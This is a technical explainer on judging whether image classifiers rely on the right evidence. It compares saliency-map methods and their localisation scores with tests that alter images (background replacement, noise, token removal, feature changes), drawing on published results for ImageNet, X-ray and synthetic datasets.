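Guided backpropagation's maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, yet the method did far better here than Grad-CAM, which passes that test. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the prediction task to rank methods. Guided backpropagation assigned 0.72 of the importance to objects, and about four fifths of that went to the target. A map that only traced edges could also reach 0.72, because the floor is plain, but it would spread the importance over every object.

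These scores are better than most users could expect, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by their results on this test, including which of ten ways to merge the colour channels. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 with the usual black baseline, but 0.71 with a baseline of the average colour, which is close to the floor's colour. The average-colour baseline also inflates the score on all objects, because pixels close to the baseline get almost no importance whatever the network does.

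It is also less certain which regions a map should highlight than in the relabelling experiments. A network might use an object's shadow to recognise its shape, and shadows were outside the marked regions. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object itself, and the scores hardly changed. The network may also have to process the other objects to rule them out as the tiny cyan sphere, in which case a map should give them some importance.

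### Cells that do not correspond to places

Grad-CAM's low score on these questions has at least two causes. First, its maps are coarse and many of the shapes are small. On large targets, its top-$k$ share rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Second, the question enters this network only after the last convolutional layer, so the feature maps are the same for every question, and Grad-CAM can reflect the question only through one weight per feature map. If a feature map responds to shiny surfaces, raising its weight brightens every shiny object, not just the sphere the question asks about.

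The same averaging can make Grad-CAM mark regions that have no effect on the output. In *CAM-based Methods Can See Through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a convolutional network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM methods they tested could still give that part positive scores.

A grid of four cells is enough to show how this happens. Let the network have one feature map $A$, and let the class score be the sum of its top row only:

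$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = 0 + 2 = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives into a single weight, $\alpha = 0.5$, and multiplies the whole feature map by it:

$$L = 0.5 \times A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest value is in the bottom row, which can't affect the score. Layer-CAM avoids this error because it multiplies each cell by its own derivative, which gives 2 in the top right cell and 0 everywhere else.

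Like Grad-CAM, Layer-CAM still computes a map over the cells of an internal grid and stretches it over the photograph. This assumes that each cell contains information only about the patch of image beneath it. In a deep convolutional network, a cell draws on a much larger area, but it usually depends most on the middle of that area, so the assumption is often roughly right.

The assumption has less support in a vision transformer because attention mixes information between patches. After a few layers, a cell that started as sky may contain information about the bear, and if later layers use that information from there, Grad-CAM and Layer-CAM will mark the sky. Skip connections help keep cells tied to their places but don't guarantee it. Many vision transformers also compute the class score from one extra cell that belongs to no patch. The derivatives for the patch cells after the last layer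 are then all zero, so the user has to choose an earlier layer for the map.

Occlusion and integrated gradients don't depend on this correspondence because they measure the effect of the input pixels. Covering the bear changes the output no matter where the network stores the information. This may partly explain why occlusion beat methods related to Grad-CAM in Kuturin and colleagues' deletion test on a transformer. When checking a transformer, it makes sense to compute at least some maps by occlusion and see whether the localisation scores agree.

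### Testing the scores themselves

Ordinary photographs have no known correct saliency map, so people judge saliency methods with substitutes such as deletion tests. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues checked which substitutes to trust by using images where the evidence was known. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes varied in colour, size, angle and position, and every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could predict the label.

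Researchers trained four networks to about 99% accuracy, computed maps with ten methods and measured how closely each map resembled the outline or area of the shape. They then calculated how well each substitute score correlated with that resemblance. Average Drop, a widely used score, had the lowest correlation. It measures how far the network's confidence falls when only the parts of the image that the map marks are kept. A map that marks the whole image gets a perfect score because nothing is removed.

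The best was their own score, ARCC, which combines three others:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed after masking the image with the first. Complexity measures how much of the image the map marks. ROAD is a deletion test that fills the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. It compares the network's confidence after removing the least important pixels with its confidence after removing the most important ones. A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. The harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 is 0.13, whereas their ordinary mean is 0.48.

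ROAD depends only on the ranking of the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in one map to the power of 1/8, which makes weak areas much brighter without changing the pixels' ranking, ROAD stayed at 0.71 but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. On FunnyBirds, a separate set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

ARCC's advantage on the shapes may come partly from the correct regions being compact and often small, because ARCC gives higher scores to maps that highlight less of the image. If a network relied on traces of file compression all over a photograph, a faithful map would be broad, and ARCC would give it a lower score. ROAD, or a deletion test with several kinds of filler, is a safer choice when the evidence might be spread out.

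### No method does well everywhere

Grad-CAM was among the best methods on pasted objects and nearly the worst on rendered shapes. Guided backpropagation did the reverse. The pasted objects were between a third and a half of the size of the scene, which is large enough for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Yang and Kim also compared a region's importance between networks or images and did not test whether the map matched the region's outline. SHAP had the best average on relabelled photographs, but its performance depended strongly on the kind of cue. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the best single result, but the same test was used to choose its settings.

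The ranking of saliency methods can also change with the network. Domeniconi and colleagues used ARCC to score maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On VGG11, a convolutional network from 2014, integrated gradients averaged 0.44 and Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.22. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent one, they averaged 0.18 and 0.47. These figures don't measure agreement with known evidence, and Grad-CAM++ used an early layer instead of the usual last one. Even so, they are a reason not to choose a method based on its results on someone else's network.

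### From planted cues to photographs

Yang and Kim accept that success on their images doesn't guarantee correct maps for real images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues' results support this. When they replaced the black backgrounds with natural ones, the methods failed in similar ways and generally scored worse. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly defends an even more artificial test, arguing that its settings may look primitive but let researchers examine a method under controlled conditions before anyone uses it.

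There are also reasons to doubt that failures on artificial tests carry over to photographs. A test may be harder in a respect that matters for a particular method. Grad-CAM did badly on small shapes, but in many ImageNet photographs the object fills most of the frame. A network trained on random labels is also unusual because it has learned to ignore the birds entirely, whereas a network trained on real photographs probably combines the animal, the background and other cues. Domeniconi and colleagues concede that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

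One clear failure on a network whose evidence is known is enough to disprove the general claim that a method's maps are faithful, but it doesn't show how often the method fails on a particular network and set of photographs. A success shows even less, because the experimenters knew where to look. Later experiments with hospital tags on X-rays test what happens when people don't know where to look.

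Zhou and colleagues' practical advice is to make a dry run before analysing the real network. For the check, this could work as follows.

1. Take the photographs intended for the check and assign their labels at random.
2. Make two training sets. In one, add a cue on the object to every image with one of the labels. In the other, add a similar cue to the background.
3. Train a network of the same design on each set, and keep it only if it is accurate on new images.
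4. Compute maps with the method and settings planned for the real network.
5. Score both sets of maps against the marked regions of the original check.

The first network relies on something inside the region and the second on something outside it, so their scores should be far apart. Suppose the average energy share on the bear is 0.75 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. A score of 0.72 for the real network would be fairly good evidence that it relies on something in the bear's region. If the second network scored 0.70 instead, the real network's 0.72 could come from a network that uses only the snow.

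## What a low score shows, and how altered images settle it

A saliency map can put its importance outside the marked region for three reasons. The network may have relied on something else, such as the snow behind a polar bear, which is the problem the check is meant to find. The network may have used the bear, but the saliency method wrongly put the importance on the snow. Or people may have drawn the region too narrowly, leaving out proper evidence that the network used. The remedy is to retrain the network in the first case, change the saliency method in the second and redraw the region in the third. The score is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which remedy is needed.

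### When context is proper evidence

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the pointing game, show two maps that they call typical failures and attribute to objects often appearing together. The map for "sink" highlights the tap, and the map for "skis" highlights the ski poles. But Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. Most people would accept a tap as evidence of a sink, so the annotated region was arguably too narrow. Ski poles are harder to defend as evidence because they are not part of the skis.

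Another of their maps comes from a network trained to label pictures from the web with about 18,000 tags. In a family photograph, the map for "couple" was on the two adults, but the map for "father" was mostly on the child. If the correct region were drawn around the man, this map would count as a miss. But a man looks much the same whether or not he has children, so the child may be the best evidence in the picture that he is a father. The network could still be wrong about an uncle or a teacher pictured with a child.

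Whether context is proper evidence depends on what the label means and where people will use the network. Poles are a good sign of skis on a slope but not in a shop's catalogue, where the skis may appear alone. Context can also be the only evidence available when the object is blurred or very small. It is best to decide what counts as proper evidence before computing the maps, because afterwards it is tempting to redraw the region around whatever the network used.

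### Radiologists and saliency maps

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding, such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and implanted devices. Two radiologists outlined the findings on X-rays from CheXpert, and these outlines served as the marked regions. Three other radiologists then marked the same X-rays and chose one point per finding for the pointing game. The researchers scored both the maps and these three radiologists by intersection over union and by the pointing game's hit rate.

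Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was between a quarter and a third lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and for lung lesions the overlap was about three quarters lower. The maps could be poor even when the network was very accurate. The network scored about 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it separated X-rays with implanted devices from those without, but its maps peaked on the device in little more than a third of cases.

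Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, an article about the study, explains that doctors want saliency maps because they could show whether a model uses the same regions as a doctor or irrelevant ones. But Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor score may be the fault of the model, the saliency method or both. They worry most that people will reject a sound model because of a bad map. They conclude that one should not rely on saliency methods to judge whether a model uses the right region.

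Some of the results point to particular causes of a low score. Grad-CAM's grid had 14 by 14 cells, and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square more than 140 pixels across. That is too coarse to outline a thin tube, whatever the network used. The outlines were also uncertain, since the radiologists' average overlap with them was no higher than 0.72 for any finding. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists', probably more because consolidation is hard to outline than because Grad-CAM located it well.

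Later work has found a similar mismatch outside medicine. On Kuturin and colleagues' AI-image detector, integrated gradients did poorly in the pointing game even though it marked regions that affected the output. Finding the cause of a low score therefore requires changing the image and measuring how the output changes.

### Replacing the background

The most direct test keeps the object and changes the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its surroundings, removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand, and pasted the rest onto new backgrounds.

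The table shows the accuracy of three ResNet50 networks. One was trained on a large set of ordinary photographs and another on about a quarter as many. The third was trained on a small set in which every object was on a background from a random class, so the background did not predict the label. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 11%.

| Test images | Large set | Small set | Small set, random backgrounds |
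|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on another background of its own class | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Object on black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance by the background gap, which is the accuracy on backgrounds of the object's own class minus the accuracy on random ones:

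$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{object on same-class background}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{object on random background})$$

The gap is 14.3 points for the first network, 20.2 for the second and about zero for the third.

Comparing the random backgrounds with the original photographs instead would exaggerate the effect. The first network lost 6.4 points merely because the researchers had cut out the object and pasted it onto another background of the right class. The control mattered even more for a ResNet50 trained on all of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell by 19.9 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but it lost 13.9 of those points even with backgrounds of the right class, so its background gap was only 6.0 points.

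A random background also removes helpful evidence and can add misleading evidence. A polar bear moved from snow to sand loses the snow, which supported the right answer, and gains sand, which may support "camel". A black background removes the helpful evidence without adding evidence for another class, and the first network was 8.5 points more accurate on black backgrounds than on random ones. This suggests that misleading evidence caused a good part of the drop in accuracy on random backgrounds, although the comparison isn't perfect because black backgrounds are themselves unusual.

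Xiao and colleagues report that for about 35% of test images, the small-set network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This probably overestimates how often the network needed the background, since its accuracy fell by 12 points even with another background of the right class. In a separate worst-case test, they searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. Because these backgrounds were chosen to mislead the network, this result doesn't show how often an ordinary background would mislead it.

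Training on random backgrounds closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original photographs by nearly 13 points. The background had therefore been useful on ordinary images, and removing a network's reliance on it isn't always an improvement. Xiao and colleagues show saliency maps for two images in which the retrained network, as expected, gave more importance to the object, but two images are too few to show how reliably this happens.

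### Adding noise to the object or the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with measured sensitivity for many more networks. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and had people outline the objects to make the RIVAL10 dataset. They gave each network a new last layer for the ten classes. All the networks were then more than 90% accurate, so large differences in accuracy could not explain the results.

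They added random noise to the object's pixels in one copy of each image and to the background's pixels in another. If $m$ is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ is the noise, the two copies are

$$x_{\text{object}} = x + n \odot m, \qquad x_{\text{background}} = x + n \odot (1-m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They cut off values outside the valid range. With about 5,000 test images, seven levels of noise and ten random patterns at each level, this made about 350,000 trials per network.

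Some networks tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divide the difference in accuracy by the largest difference that the network's average accuracy permits. If $a_o$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_b$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ their mean, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_b - a_o}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

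Relative foreground sensitivity runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that noise on the object does more harm. Suppose one network is 90% accurate with a noisy background and 70% accurate with a noisy object. Its score is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5, because the accuracies differ by 20 points and could differ by at most 40 with the same average. A network with accuracies of 60% and 40% has the same difference of 20 points but scores only 0.2, because its accuracies could differ by up to 100 points.

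On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but the difference varied widely with how they had been trained. ResNets with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, scored lowest. The difference also varied by class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

The researchers then ran a version of the check on the same networks. They computed Grad-CAM maps, kept the pixels with at least half of the maximum importance, and measured their overlap with the object masks. The average overlap was similar across networks, although relative foreground sensitivity differed greatly. The adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap even though they were the most sensitive to the background relative to the object. Comparing the networks by overlap alone would have missed this.

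The maps were more useful for finding problems within a class. Moayeri and colleagues scored each image by how much more importance the map gave to the object than to the background. The images with the lowest scores included ships where the map highlighted the water or coast and birds where it highlighted twigs. In the noise test, these classes had also shown strong sensitivity to the background. A low score can therefore be a good reason to inspect an image, even if the average score is a poor way to compare networks.

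Noise has its own drawbacks as a test. Adding the same amount to every pixel disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, though Moayeri and colleagues found nearly the same trends when they held the total equal. Noise on the background can also disrupt how a network processes the object, because the network combines information from neighbouring areas. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network used the background. The adversarially trained ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, which is consistent with the noise results.

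### Removing parts of the image from a transformer

With a vision transformer, researchers can remove part of an image without choosing a colour, blur or noise to put in its place. The transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token, and it can process an image with some tokens missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed tokens in this way to measure how much networks rely on what lies outside the object's box.

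Their networks divide an image into 196 tokens. Kang and colleagues removed one token at a time and recorded the drop in the probability of the true class $c$:

$$\Delta_k = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{-k})$$

Here $x_{-k}$ is the image without token $k$. They then computed two ratios. The mean ratio divides the average influence of the tokens outside the box by the average inside, like the outside-to-inside ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for saliency maps. The peak ratio divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside. A ratio above 1 means the tokens outside the box had more influence by that measure.

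Kang and colleagues compared three networks with the same design but different training. One learned from labelled images throughout. The other two first learned from unlabelled images, one using DINO and the other using MAE. In DINO, a network learns to match another network's output. In MAE, it learns to fill in missing parts of images. The researchers set aside photographs in which the box covered more than 160 tokens. The table gives averages for the 26,317 remaining ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly.

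| Training | Mean ratio | Peak ratio | Mean ratio, smallest boxes | Peak ratio, smallest boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

In all three networks, tokens inside the box had more influence on average than tokens outside it, and DINO's network relied least on the outside tokens. The design alone therefore doesn't determine how much a network uses the surroundings.

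Kang and colleagues consider the peak ratio better at detecting reliance on the surroundings when the object is small. But the ratio rises for small boxes partly because they contain fewer tokens. If a box covers 20 of the 196 tokens and influence is spread at random, the most influential token will be outside the box about 90% of the time. The mean ratio doesn't have this bias, and it was lower for the smallest boxes than for all boxes together. A high peak ratio for a small object therefore needs to be compared with the ratio random influence would produce, just as a localisation score needs a baseline.

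Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred images with high ratios to find out why the influence was outside the box. In some, the network used a watermark, which is a clear case of improper evidence. In others, the problem was the box. For example, in two photographs of rapeseed fields, one box contained only a few plants, while the other contained the whole field. The classes "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck" were among those with the highest peak ratios for every network. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single token, so the network has to use the players and the rest of the scene. The photographs of space bars were nearly identical to those of typewriter keyboards, which are a separate class.

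A more precise region doesn't solve most of these problems. On photographs with both boxes and object masks, Kang and colleagues found that switching to masks usually changed the ratios by less than 0.05. The larger changes occurred with diagonal or sparse objects, which fill little of their boxes. A tight mask around a ping-pong ball still excludes the table, and people have to decide whether the table counts as part of the right region.

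The method also worked on mammograms, where tissue outside the breast influenced some networks. Since the influence scores are measured changes in the output, an unfaithful map is less likely to explain this than it would be with Grad-CAM. Removing tokens one at a time can still miss reliance on a large background. If snow fills 100 tokens, removing any one may hardly change the output because the other 99 contain the same evidence. Testing for that would require removing all the tokens outside the box together.

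### Reading the map and the altered image together

The table below combines a saliency map with background replacement for a photograph of a polar bear on snow. "Changed" means the score for "polar bear" is clearly lower on random backgrounds than on other snowy backgrounds, averaged over several of each. The comparison uses other snowy backgrounds instead of the original photograph because cutting out the bear and pasting it onto a new background can also affect the score.

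| | Output unchanged | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Map on the bear** | The network probably relies on the bear, and the map agrees. | The network relies at least partly on the snow, and the map missed it. |
| **Map off the bear** | The map is probably unfaithful. | The network relies on the snow, and the map found it. |

If the map highlights the bear and the output doesn't change when the bear is shown on sand, the altered images provide most of the evidence that the network relies on the bear. A map that only highlights the centre of the frame might also overlap the bear, but that wouldn't explain the unchanged output. The result doesn't show which property of the bear the network used.

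If the map highlights the bear but the output changes when sand replaces the snow, the network may need both the bear and the snow. A map with its peak on the bear would then be correct but incomplete, and the pointing game would miss the omission because it checks only the peak. Checking the "polar bear" logit also helps, because the probability of "polar bear" can fall merely because the sand raises the "camel" logit.

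If the map highlights areas off the bear but changing the snow leaves the output unchanged, the map may be faulty. It's also possible that the cut-out included something outside the marked region, such as the bear's shadow, that the network relied on. Or the bear and the snow may each be enough on their own, as in the occlusion example. Changing the bear while keeping the snow helps distinguish these explanations. If the output falls, the network relies on the bear, and a map that gives the bear no importance is wrong. If the output doesn't fall, covering both will show whether either one is enough.

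If the saliency map highlights the area around the bear instead of the bear, and altering that area changes the output, then the network does rely on the surroundings and the map is correct. People must still decide whether the surroundings are proper evidence, because altering the image can't show that. For "sink", the same result would mean only that the network relied on the tap or something else around the basin.

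Over many images, the useful result is how often each combination of map location and output change occurs. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 maps miss the marked region. If replacing the background changes the output for 150 of those images, most of the misses reflect reliance on the background. If it changes the output for only 10, the saliency method is more likely to be wrong. The test should also include a random sample of the 800 images whose maps hit the region, because a network can rely on the background even when its maps highlight the object, and testing only the misses would not detect this.

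### Limits of altered images

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves traces that a network could respond to. Xiao and colleagues mention rough edges and small remnants of the original background around their cut-outs. Pasting onto another background of the same class controls for this reasonably well, provided the cut-outs are the same in both conditions. Removing the object also leaves traces, because when Xiao and colleagues replaced the object's box with a strip of background, the size of the box still gave some information. A network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of these background-only images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing.

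The choice of filling matters because every filling is unusual in some way. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore uses three plain backgrounds for its cut-out objects: black, white, and random noise with strong coarse patterns and weak fine detail. A result that holds for all three is less likely to come from one particular filling. Realistic scenery generated by a program would look less unusual, but the program may add patterns learned from its training data. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs because one might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, the object they had removed.

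The result of replacing the background is harder to interpret when the evidence extends over both object and background, as the compression traces do in Kuturin and colleagues' images. The traces remain on the object, so the output may stay the same and the network may seem to rely on the object itself. Saving the edited image can also alter the traces everywhere, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the new background. The brightness or grain that one hospital's scanner gives to an X-ray causes the same problem. A test for such a cue has to alter the whole image, for example by converting every file to the same format, or use images from a hospital where the cue is not correlated with the diagnosis.

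## What a high score shows

Suppose a polar bear classifier's maps highlight the bears, score well above every control map and come from a method that did well in a dry run. These results still don't show that the classifier uses the right kind of evidence within that region. Besides the object's shape, colour and texture, a network can use a mark printed on the object or the object's sharpness against a blurred background.

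*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that estimates people's ages. The network's saliency maps for three faces were all bright around the eyes. Closer analysis showed that it had put one person in the 3–7 age group because of large irises and round eyes, and another in the over-60 group because of wrinkles and tear sacs around the eyes. If the marked region were the eyes, both maps would score well, even though the network relied on different features.

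Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, separates the features that an ordinary map adds together. It is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only the part of the class score that goes through one chosen filter $k$, which gives a separate map $M^{(k)}$ for that filter. Over all the filters of a layer, these maps add up to the ordinary one:

$$M_p = \sum_k M_p^{(k)}$$

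Suppose two networks each have one filter that responds to red and another that responds to stripes. A pixel on a bird's red stripe might get 0.9 from the red filter and 0.1 from the stripe filter in one network, and the reverse in the other. The ordinary saliency map gives the pixel 1.0 in both cases, and a localisation score uses only that total.

Achtibat and colleagues work out what a filter responds to by looking at the images in which it contributed most to the output. When they did this for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, they found that the most important feature was the dotted pattern of its feathers, although the ordinary saliency map was brightest on the head. They acknowledge that naming a filter's feature is subjective, so this kind of analysis is better for suggesting what a network uses than for proving it.

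### Colour, texture and watermarks

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives the clearest example of colour as a shortcut. It uses handwritten digits in which each number had its own colour in the training images, but not in the test images. A small convolutional network classified 100% of the training images correctly and 23% of the test images. When the network labelled a zero as a nine, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, which had the colour of the nines in the training set. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels here, so a localisation score cannot show which of them the network used.

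Texture is also part of the object. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) tested networks on images filtered to keep only certain spatial frequencies, meaning patterns of a certain fineness. A ResNet50 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognised zebras and Siamese cats from the remaining patterns, which looked like texture. Stripes are good evidence of a zebra on a savannah, but poor evidence where other striped objects are common, such as in a furniture shop.

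Even when texture is the proper evidence, a saliency map that highlights the right texture doesn't mean the prediction is right. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a network that identifies tree species from photographs of bark. It misclassified 88 test images. For misclassified images, the maps for the correct species and the predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. The network had used the right region but could not tell the two species apart.

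A watermark can be inside the marked region too. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that ResNet50's maps for "carton" highlighted the watermark. Since photographers usually put the carton in the centre, a box drawn around it would often include the watermark. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has a watermark, and the network classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

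Li and colleagues then added a similar watermark to every validation image. ResNet50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. In one example, it classified an image of a goldfish as a carton. Every other model they tested also lost accuracy, with the smallest drop being 3.1 points. The added text differed from the text in the training images, so the networks seem to respond to the presence of such writing rather than to the specific words.

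How likely the check is to catch a mark like this depends on where the mark is. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) mentions that carton photographs often also have a web domain or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. Importance in that corner would usually lower the localisation score, while importance on the central watermark would usually raise it.

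Writing in an image can be a shortcut for some classes and reasonable evidence for others. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of characters to 998 images and measured how well each class score separated the altered images from the originals, across 20 networks. Chinese characters affected the scores for classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no particular connection with writing. Latin letters mostly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is reasonable evidence.

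### Changing the feature without moving it

Replacing the background can't reveal a shortcut that is part of the object, because the shortcut stays in the image. A test has to change the feature itself. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. They removed colour by converting the images to grey, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts.

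The table shows how much of its original accuracy a standard ResNet50 kept.

| Change to the image | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Texture reduced | 80% |
| Shuffled on a 3 by 3 grid | 83% |
| Shuffled on a 6 by 6 grid | 28% |

People kept 76% on the 6 by 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mostly on the shapes of small parts. This contradicts a common view, based on pictures like the cat with elephant skin, that convolutional networks mainly use texture. The researchers object that the second object's texture often covers the background of these pictures too, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. A forced choice also shows only which feature determines the network's answer when two conflict, and the network may still rely on the other feature in ordinary photographs.

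Their comparison is somewhat uneven because, by their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. The network would therefore probably keep less than 80% of its accuracy if all the texture were gone.

The result also depends on training and subject matter. A ResNet50 trained with more modern techniques kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. So a medical classifier may not use shape, even though ImageNet classifiers do.

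One can check this by making such changes only inside the marked region. If a network recognises taxis by their yellow paint, repainting them blue would lower the score for "taxi" even though nothing had moved. Repainting them a slightly different yellow would be a useful control, since any edit may affect the output a little.

### Training networks to keep their maps inside a mask

If well-placed maps meant that a network used the right evidence, training it to produce such maps should make it more accurate on images where the shortcut no longer works. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected this and tested it on three tasks. In each task, a shortcut predicted the label in the training images but mostly or always pointed to the wrong label in the test images.

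- *Crosses.* Each artificial image contains one or two crosses in random places, and the network has to tell which. In training, a small box is in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right if there are two. In the test images, the corners are swapped. The marked region is the crosses.
- *Enlarged heart.* Chest X-rays come from two collections, PadChest and NIH. PadChest supplies 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts in the training set and 10% in the test set. The marked region is a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, because earlier networks had often used the patient's shoulder.
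- *Pneumonia.* The X-ray beam passes through the chest from front to back or from back to front. One view supplies 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other view does so in testing. The marked region consists of expert-drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network that relies on a shortcut can score lower if the shortcut's link to the disease is reversed. The measure of overlap is the intersection over union between the region and the map's highest pixels, keeping as many pixels as the region contains.

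They compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two of these penalise importance outside the region directly. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the logits of the two classes, GradMask minimises

$$L + \lambda \left\lVert (1-m) \odot \frac{\partial |S_1 - S_0|}{\partial x} \right\rVert$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) uses the gradient of the log probabilities instead.

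The other three use a copy of the image, $x_m$, in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal activations $h$ for the two versions:

$$L + \lambda \left\lVert h(x_m) - h(x) \right\rVert$$

The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, and trains the classifier to prevent this. The masked method trains the classifier on the shuffled copies and tests it on whole images.

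On the cross images, overlap and AUC rose together. The ordinary network learned to use the box and had an AUC of about 0 on the shifted images, while networks whose maps highlighted the crosses generally did much better. On the X-rays, this relationship did not hold. The table gives averages over ten networks per method, with overlap for input gradient (G) and integrated gradients (IG) maps.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, G | Heart, IG | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, G | Pneumonia, IG |
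|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap of its integrated gradients fell from 0.05 to 0.02. (The change in overlap is described in one sentence of the paper as a minor increase, but the table and the conclusions show a decrease.) GradMask had the best input-gradient overlap, 0.17, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing.

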